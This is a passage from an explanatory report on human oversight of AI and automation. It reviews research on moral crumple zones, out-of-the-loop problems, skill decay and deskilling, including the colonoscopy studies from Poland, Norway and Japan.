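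Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the individual overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The person must have causal power, so that their actions can make a real difference to the risk the system poses. They must have epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. They must have the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. They must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

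The physicians who let the bad acne prescription through illustrate how these conditions can fail. Dr Adams lacked epistemic access because she could not recognise the nodules. Dr Brown was skimming, which is mainly a failure of self-control. Dr Clark lacked causal power, having too little time or authority to object. A physician whose bonus depended on the number of approvals might meet all three conditions and still lack fitting intentions.

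Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions for effective oversight. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so it overlaps with the other conditions. They still think a person without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be effective at all. The conditions are also a matter of degree. For example, someone who reviews acne creams needs less knowledge than someone who reviews treatment for chest pain.

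These conditions apply to the person overseeing the system, so an engineer's understanding cannot substitute for Dr Davis's. They are therefore a better guide than tracing wherever safety depends on the operator, as it partly does under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### When the operator takes the blame

For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An operator who lacks one of them should not take the blame for a failure, but such operators often do. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person with limited control over an automated system who protects the system by absorbing the blame when it fails.

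One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice over and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. The official French report described several causes, while American headlines focused on the pilots.

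Elish thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules for approving autopilots encourage it. Under those rules, an autopilot has worked correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts only as human error.

Courts can reach similar results. In 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using as a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software misclassified her, the Volvo's own safety features were off while that software was driving, and the safety driver did not brake in time. According to Abbink and colleagues, the court found only the safety driver liable, although the US transport safety board also named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause. The driver may well have deserved some of the blame, since she was reportedly watching a television programme, but other people had made the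 decisions about the software and the brakes.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents late, after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain.

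Flight 447 is harder to judge because the pilots did make a fatal mistake. Elish notes a suggestion that deskilling was a main reason they could not recover the aircraft. As with the drunk driver, whether people are to blame for lacking a skill depends partly on how they came to lack it. A doctor who knows that her skill is fading and skips the refresher sessions her hospital offers is partly responsible for the errors she later misses. If nobody warned Dr Davis and the hospital gave her no time to practise, the hospital bears most of the responsibility.

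Operators may also feel less responsible when a system leaves them little to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and a simulated AI system let participants choose from six, four, two or only one of them. Participants could also reject every option they were given. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-option group had also made more accurate decisions in the earlier emergencies, where the system always left the correct option available.

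The participants were novices in a simulation, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, approving a single finished recommendation is close to what Dr Davis does all day. If the feeling of responsibility weakens in real workplaces too, tracing becomes harder to satisfy, because it requires someone who sees themselves as answerable. Faas and colleagues warn against pseudo-choices, such as a useless second option that an employer adds only to make operators feel responsible again. These choices give operators no real control.

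### Control without autonomy, and autonomy without control

Ms Green supervises a system that decides benefits claims. She knows the rules well, understands where the system tends to go wrong, and has the time and authority to correct it. If it wrongly refuses a claim and she carelessly lets the refusal stand, it is fair to blame her. But she thinks the rules are cruel, and the law does not allow her to depart from them. The system is under meaningful human control, since it tracks the legislators' reasons and its actions trace back to her. Yet she has little autonomy at work, because she spends her day carrying out values she rejects.

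Mr Hall takes a driverless taxi home from the pub. He has thought about the risks, could have taken the bus, and would make the same choice again. He does not know how the car works and cannot steer it, so he has no meaningful control over it, and it would be absurd to blame him if it crashed. But he has acted on his own values, and he is probably safer than if he had driven. Abbink and colleagues use drunk driving to make a similar point, that human control should not be overrated.

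Dr Davis has lost some control and some autonomy because she can no longer diagnose. The hospital could regain control of its system by hiring a second doctor who can still diagnose and has time to check the system's work. Patients would be safer, and it would be clearer who should answer for a missed infection. But Dr Davis still could not take the job in the remote clinic.

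## How does delegation weaken skill and the ability to step in?

Dr Davis saw patients throughout the ten years in which she lost the ability to diagnose. She gave up only one part of the work, reaching a diagnosis before the system gave her one. Research on automated machinery, much of it older than modern AI, helps explain how giving up that one part could be enough for her to lose the skill.

### What automation leaves for people

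In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of taking over when something goes wrong. These tasks tend to be hard, and the operator gets less practice for them because the machine now does the routine work.

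One of her examples is moving a process from one output level to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots, corrects too far, and makes the output swing around the target. Operators who have only watched for a long time may perform like novices, because their sense of when and how strongly to adjust fades without use. If the output swings after they take over, they also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the adjustment. People usually take over because something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual then.

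Knowledge fades too. Bainbridge argued that people remember what they use often, and that they learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. This failure to develop skills, or never-skilling, is a separate risk from deskilling, the loss of existing skills that the former manual operators faced.

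She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in training. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, described a similar "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely people are to be able to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to people who oversee AI agents.

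### Out of the loop

An operator whose skills have not declined may still struggle to take over after a period of only watching, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

Researchers call this feel for the current state of things situation awareness, and divide it into perceiving, understanding and predicting. A driver might see brake lights ahead, understand that the traffic is stopping, and predict that the lorry behind will not stop in time.

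In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, did some or all of the work and then failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that people in this experiment lost understanding but could still perceive basic information. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving answers. For AI, this suggests that telling people to pay attention may not be enough. However, the experiment measured a temporary loss of awareness, not the fading of a skill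 over years.

It also matters which part of a task people hand over. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. At ten levels of automation, the computer took over different combinations of watching the screen, thinking of strategies, choosing one and carrying it out. In some trials, the students had to take full control for one minute at three random moments. In others, the experimenters froze the screen and asked them what was happening and what would happen next.

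In Endsley and Kaber's (1999) *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan. But handing over the carrying-out made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. Their awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for the screen. So delegating a decision does not always reduce awareness, at least in a short, simple task.

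In the driving simulator study *Highly automated driving* (2025), 63 drivers took over from an automated car without hitting anything and 50 had a collision. The drivers who avoided a collision had higher situation awareness on average, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

### What changes for the operator

Delegation can affect an operator in several ways at once. Suppose Ms Irving assesses loan applications at a bank, and the bank gives her a system that recommends a decision on each one.

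Most obviously, she gets less practice. She used to weigh each applicant's income against their debts, and now she reads the AI's conclusion. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

She also gets less feedback on her own judgement. When she made the decisions herself, she could see which borrowers fell behind and learn, for example, that she had been too generous to seasonal workers. Now a missed payment shows that the system's recommendation was wrong, but if she never formed her own view, she can't find out whether it would have been better. She may also learn the wrong things from the system. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) argues that such mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, whenever people absorb a system's errors without checking them.

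She also knows less about each case. She knows that the system rated an applicant's income as stable, but she may not have noticed that the employer on the payslip closed last month.

Her confidence may fall. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their ability to diagnose after relying on decision-support systems. Some experiments with learners suggest that she may also become less willing to persist with a difficult application when the system is down.

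These changes happen at different speeds. Ms Irving could probably recover her picture of a case by spending twenty minutes with the file, but she could not recover a lost skill that way. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a person's readiness to think for themselves, which varies over minutes or hours, from the underlying competence, which erodes over weeks to years. They warn that a design that restores only readiness could make people feel in control without making them able to decide well.

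### Which skills fade fastest?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how quickly people lose skills they don't use. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that long without practice would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

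People lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks that demand accuracy than at those that demand speed. Diagnosing a rash and assessing a loan are mostly cognitive and demand accuracy, so skill at both is vulnerable. However, people lost less skill at natural tasks than at artificial ones, which should help Dr Davis and Ms Irving.

A review of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. Losses were again greater for tasks with heavy cognitive demands, and also for "closed-loop" tasks, which have a fixed sequence of steps and a definite end, such as starting up a machine. Longer gaps generally meant larger losses, but the relationship was not linear.

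There is less evidence on long gaps than these figures suggest. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 1,344 results on skills that involve movement, notes that earlier reviews used a modest number of studies, most with short gaps.

This research is also hard to apply to AI because it mainly concerns people who stopped doing a task, whereas Dr Davis looked at rashes every day. She probably kept some skills, such as describing a rash, better than someone who had left medicine would have. The research gives good reason to expect that skill will fade in the parts of a task people stop doing, but it can't show how quickly that happens when they keep doing the rest.

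### Why people may not notice

People who stop doing a task know that they are out of practice. Someone who hasn't spoken French for ten years, for example, does not expect to be fluent. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue that experts who use AI lack this clue, because they still do the task but no longer use the skill.

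They give the example of a surgeon with an AI assistant. The surgeon still operates regularly and successfully, so nothing seems wrong, but the assistant may be choosing the technique or identifying the anatomical landmarks. The surgeon may never consider how an operation would go without it. Similarly, a radiologist may feel capable of finding abnormalities while becoming worse at telling similar ones apart. Trainees who have always had help may mistake their assisted performance for their own ability.

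Macnamara and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and they wrote that they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. They inferred the risk of skill loss from older automation and from the finding that cognitive skills fade faster than other skills. The argument is plausible. Even if it doesn't hold for every expert, a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors can still diagnose without AI should test their unaided performance instead of relying on their own assessment.

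### When the system gives no sign of failure

An operator can safely rely on a system if it is obvious when to stop relying on it. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She warned that automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was. When it stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In another case, an airliner crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wings correctly for take-off, and the alarm meant to warn them failed.

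Silent failure is therefore older than AI, but engineers have had some success in making conventional machines give warnings. Macnamara and colleagues note that an autopilot typically disengages and hands control to the pilots when conditions go outside its normal limits. Pilots also memorise what to do when particular warning lights come on. Buijsman and colleagues point out that when the Boeing 737 Max failed in ways its pilots had not been trained for, people recognised this as a serious design error.

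AI systems, by contrast, become less reliable when a case differs from their training examples, and the user usually gets no warning that this has happened. If a beekeeper applies for a loan and the system has never processed a beekeeper's accounts, Ms Irving may receive a recommendation that looks the same as all the others. Designers can make a system refer unusual cases to a person, as the Utah acne app does, but this helps only when the system can detect that a case is unusual.

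When a system gives no warning, the operator has to spot the error from the details of the case. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) studied drivers whose automated car failed without any alarm. Displays designed to improve the drivers' situation awareness helped them take over, and the statistical analysis suggested that this was largely because the displays helped them notice the problem themselves. Ms Irving would also have to notice that something about the beekeeper's accounts was odd, and delegation may have weakened the knowledge and attention she needs to do that.

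Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, judging which of those decisions to accept is an impossible task for a human. That seems too strong for decisions about loans or rashes, since a person who is worse than the system on average can still catch some of its errors. For example, a loan assessor who knows that a local factory has just closed may be right about a case the system gets wrong.

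### One error in a thousand cases

Suppose Ms Irving handles 20 applications a day and the system makes one mistake in every 1,000. A case that needs correcting then comes up about once every 50 working days, or five times a year. Before the bank introduced the system, she would have made 1,000 decisions herself in that time. Now she approves the system's answer 1,000 times, or ideally approves it 999 times and corrects it once.

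If the mistakes occur at random, she has about a one in seven chance of going 100 working days without seeing any. She will see each kind of mistake only about once a year if there are five equally common kinds.

It is hard to stay alert for such rare errors. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

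How much practice Ms Irving loses depends on how she reviews the applications. If she works through each file before looking at the recommendation, she still makes nearly 1,000 decisions. If she reads the recommendation first and looks for obvious problems, she makes far fewer, and if she skims, she makes almost none. The bank would record 1,000 completed cases whichever way she worked.

The system may still be well worth having. If Ms Irving used to get 2% of applications wrong, she made 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases. With the system there is only one, even if she never catches it. The problem arises when conditions change. If a recession made the system wrong in one case out of 20, a case would need correcting every day. Ms Irving would then need the skill she used to practise 20 times a day, and her screen might not show that the error rate had risen.

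A better system would make its errors even rarer. At one mistake in 10,000, she would see one about every two years.

### Does losing skill lead to more delegation?

These effects could form a loop. Ms Irving delegates and gets less practice, so her skill declines. She then trusts her own judgement less, delegates more and practises even less.

The first two steps have the best support. Someone who only approves decisions gets less practice at making them, and research on skill retention shows that unused skills decline. How much skill people keep by reviewing decisions remains uncertain.

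The next step, from lower skill to lower confidence, is less certain. Buijsman and colleagues expect confidence to fall, whereas Macnamara and colleagues think experts may not notice their decline. Both could be right about different people, or about different kinds of confidence. Ms Irving might be sure that she is good at her job and still feel nervous about doing it without the system. The loop could continue even if her confidence does not fall, since people also delegate because it is quick and easy.

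Some experimental evidence supports the idea that lower confidence leads to more delegation. In a simulated warehouse task, people used automation more when they trusted it more and themselves less. But the experiment did not follow anyone through years of declining skill.

In their theory of the whole loop, Margondai and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain threshold people find it hard to go back to deciding for themselves, and may eventually come to prefer being dependent. In Prunkl's terms, a loss of agency would then have led to adaptive preference formation, which threatens authenticity. These suggestions are conjecture, and Margondai and colleagues call even the evidence for skill loss "convergent rather than conclusive", partly because cause and effect may run the other way. For example, people with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more because they get lost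 without it.

They also accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so Ms Irving might recover much of hers after a few weeks of making her own decisions. That would be soon enough if the bank planned to retire the system, but not if it failed suddenly while customers were waiting.

People sometimes resist handing control to automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

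## Have experienced professionals lost skills through automation and AI?

The best evidence of deskilling would compare the same people's unaided performance before and after a period of relying on a system. Few studies have both measurements. Researchers studying older automation mostly tested people only afterwards, or asked them what they had forgotten.

### Airline pilots in a simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in aircraft whose computers handled much of the work, but all had learned to fly without those computers.

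One part of the test covered hand-eye skill, meaning reading the instruments and moving the controls. The pilots followed a planned route with the autopilot on, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, then by hand from the basic instruments. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error.

The pilots mostly kept their hand-flying skills. As they approached the airport area, they missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the steering display and 15% by hand without it, but the differences were not statistically significant. They almost never went off course. They struggled more when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy moment in which speed errors reached 38% in one of the two hand-flown conditions, against 6% in the other. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with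 all the aids switched off, so the group still performed well.

The other part of the test covered cognitive skill. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. None of them still practised this. All but one could tune in a beacon, but they had more frequent and more serious problems keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. They missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with under 1,000 feet for those they missed while flying the computer's route by hand. Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, and the pilots had trouble recognising the failures without it.

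A lack of practice does not fully explain the contrast, because few pilots practised flying from the basic instruments either. The type of skill seems to matter too. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who stopped flying for four months also kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their cognitive skill.

Checking the computer's work as it goes along may also help pilots keep their skills. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but only 7% of the time when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks. With only 16 pilots, however, the link is uncertain, and it could run the other way if pilots who understand navigation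 better find it easier to stay interested.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. Their study is better evidence of which skills are vulnerable than of how much skill pilots lose.

### Air France Flight 447

In one of the simulated failures, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. A similar fault, caused by ice, began the events that led to the crash of Air France Flight 447.

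The pilots had trouble understanding what was happening to the aircraft, the kind of cognitive difficulty that Casner and colleagues observed. Deskilling is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but the sudden handover, the sensors' known weakness and the design of the controls also contributed.

The French accident investigators also found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Part of the problem therefore looks more like never-skilling, where people never learn a skill, than like losing one. The crash shows how dangerous a missing skill can be, but it is weak evidence that automation took the skill away.

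### Auditors and accountants

Auditors have long used decision aids, programs that guide them through judgements about a company's accounts. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier research and reports that long-term use of these aids reduced auditors' knowledge, including their knowledge of how to do the work. Findings about other business software are mixed. One study found no deskilling among users of a company-wide planning system, while another found that people came to know less about their task but more about the software.

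Knowing the software is a reasonable substitute for knowing the task as long as the software remains available. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees that had used a specialised program for more than a decade to account for its fixed assets (long-term assets such as machinery). The program was not AI, but it did nearly all of the work. In 2015 the managers replaced it with a general accounting system that lacked this function, and the accountants had to calculate by hand, typically in a spreadsheet, how much value the assets lost each year.

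*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that some accountants found they had lost some of the expertise they needed and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An accountant who misreports a company's taxes can be held legally responsible and, in extreme cases, go to prison.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this kind of deskilling latent, because it has no visible effect while the automation works. The case fits Macnamara and colleagues' argument that experts may not notice their own decline. But the evidence comes from 18 interviews, and only a few interviewees had worked directly with the program. The researchers did not test anyone's skill before or after the change. Some of the difficulty may also have come from the extra work and the unfamiliar system, which would have troubled even accountants whose skills were intact.

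### The Polish colonoscopy study

A study of colonoscopy in Poland comes closer to the ideal evidence because it compared the same doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

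*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the system arrived with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, so that the doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

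Before their centres introduced the AI system, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true effect could be fairly small or very large. It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

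On the days when the system was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734 patients). This was higher than on the days when it was off, but lower than the 28.4% that the endoscopists had achieved before they had the system. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that the AI made colonoscopy worse overall, but they also show no clear gain to offset the apparent loss.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI. If endoscopists in a trial get worse at working without AI, the AI will look better by comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists who worked without AI in those trials had also been using it.

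In a comment published with the study, the endoscopist Omer Ahmad called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*). Other researchers were less sure that AI had caused the fall.

### What else could explain the fall?

The patients differed between the two periods. The later group was slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas, but it also included more men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the result hardly changed. Zhou still suspects that other differences between the patients influenced it. Budzyń's team did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for that.

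The workload also changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. Tired or hurried endoscopists might miss more. But these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies, for patients with symptoms or other medical reasons. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more diagnostic patients, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen by much less than these figures suggest. The suspension is still a problem for the study, because it brought in patients from the waiting list at about the same time as the AI system arrived.

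The study also has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back out. Endoscopists who rush this find fewer adenomas. If those in the study were rushing, the reason could have been that they had more patients, or that they had got used to a system that pointed things out. AI would have contributed only in the second case, and even then the endoscopists would not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

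Some of the other results did not clearly fall. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not quite statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same. Endoscopists found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find the lack of a significant fall in either adenoma count hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. That seems too strong for the total number of adenomas, which fell by about a fifth, much like the main result. The steady number of advanced adenomas is more reassuring, but they turned up only about once in every 16 colonoscopies, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

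The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the group, the detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so a few individuals or one centre may be responsible for much of the result. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this centre may have had an unusually good three months before it introduced AI.

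Osmani also doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues likewise argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would be unlikely to change much in so short a time, but they conclude from this that the passage of time alone probably does not explain the fall. If well-established skills are that stable, a few months of AI use are also less likely to have eroded them.

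Attention could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they worked without AI. This would make them more like Dr Brown, who skims the acne cases, than Dr Adams, who cannot recognise the nodules. A separate experiment found that people's eyes moved less across the screen during a colonoscopy when AI was marking growths for them. It did not test whether this continued once the AI was off, but a habit of waiting for the marks could carry over. Retesting the endoscopists on recorded colonoscopies, without AI or time pressure, would help distinguish lapsed attention from lost skill.

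A letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offers a more favourable interpretation. They suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI to spot growths may give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this reliance becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. This is possible, but the study did not measure whether the endoscopists improved at anything else.

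In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the fall in detection is large enough to take seriously, but too many things changed at once to attribute it confidently to AI.

### Have other studies found the same fall?

A trial in Norway did not find that endoscopists lost skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven were less experienced, with between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted how often they found at least one polyp (a growth)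 of five millimetres or larger.

| Study and group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The percentages can be compared across each row but not directly between the two countries, because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

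The experienced Norwegian endoscopists performed about as well after using AI as before. Three of the six got worse and three got better, as one would expect if the AI had no lasting effect. The less experienced group did better while they had the AI, but the improvement did not clearly last. Their rate was later 36.3%, up from 31.9%, but the difference disappears once the analysis accounts for which endoscopists did the work. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, so the other four had much more influence on the overall rate.

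The trial therefore neither supports nor refutes the Polish result. Allowing for chance, the figures for the experienced group are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial also left out growths smaller than five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. The order of the three periods was fixed, so any skill the endoscopists gained from further experience could have hidden a loss.

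It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI enough to lose any skill. Their detection rate did not rise with it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Some of the endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Other hospitals have seen little benefit from the same system. In a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with it and 41.8% without.

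Pedersen and colleagues also emphasise that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any decline might therefore disappear once people have worked without the system for a while, which would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. In that case, performance would recover at a hospital that gave up AI altogether, but not at one that uses it most days and occasionally has to do without.

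A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing, because its endoscopists also kept using AI and their unaided performance did not decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) followed one hospital that had installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, it compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at working without it, while those who had started below that rate showed no significant change.

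The three-year period makes this a better test of lasting effects than the Polish study, but it also gave the endoscopists more time to improve for other reasons, such as ordinary experience, which could have hidden a gradual loss of skill. The study covered a single hospital, and its research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out. The editorial treats the results as reassuring, but mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

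*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different concern. Endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But the study did not assign patients to rooms at random, so the rooms without AI may have had more patients with serious disease. Even if the letter is right, the problem would be how endoscopists perform with AI, not what they can still do without it.

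Together, the Norwegian and Japanese results make it less likely that AI causes a large and lasting loss of detection skill in every experienced endoscopist. AI could still cause a smaller loss, a temporary one, or one that occurs only in some workplaces. A stronger trial would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it at regular intervals. The group that never used AI would show how much performance changes over time anyway.

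### Worry and measured loss

Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of health-care workers in the United States in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures measure worry about skill loss, so news coverage of the Polish study could raise them even if nobody's skill had changed.

Measurements of what professionals can do without AI are much rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill retention in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese studies add to that evidence, but they concern the same task. Spotting a growth on a screen mainly requires perception and sustained attention. Dr Davis also has to ask about symptoms, weigh possible causes and explain her conclusion, and her hospital cannot learn from a colonoscopy study how well those skills survive.

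## Does AI help keep people from learning skills?

The Polish endoscopists learned to find growths long before they had AI. People who use AI from the start of a job may never learn the skill. Suppose Ms Irving's bank hires a trainee, Mr Jones, and the system recommends a decision on every application from his first day. The bank could find out whether this keeps trainees from learning by giving the system to a random half of them and later testing them all without it.

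Researchers have run experiments of this kind with school pupils, university students, programmers and lawyers. Some found that AI help left people less able to work alone, while others found that people learned from it.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two kinds of AI help in high-school maths. Nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school behind the study. One group practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Another practised with a GPT-4 tutor that had input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group used traditional materials such as textbooks and no AI. The AI sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three school years, according to the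 abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

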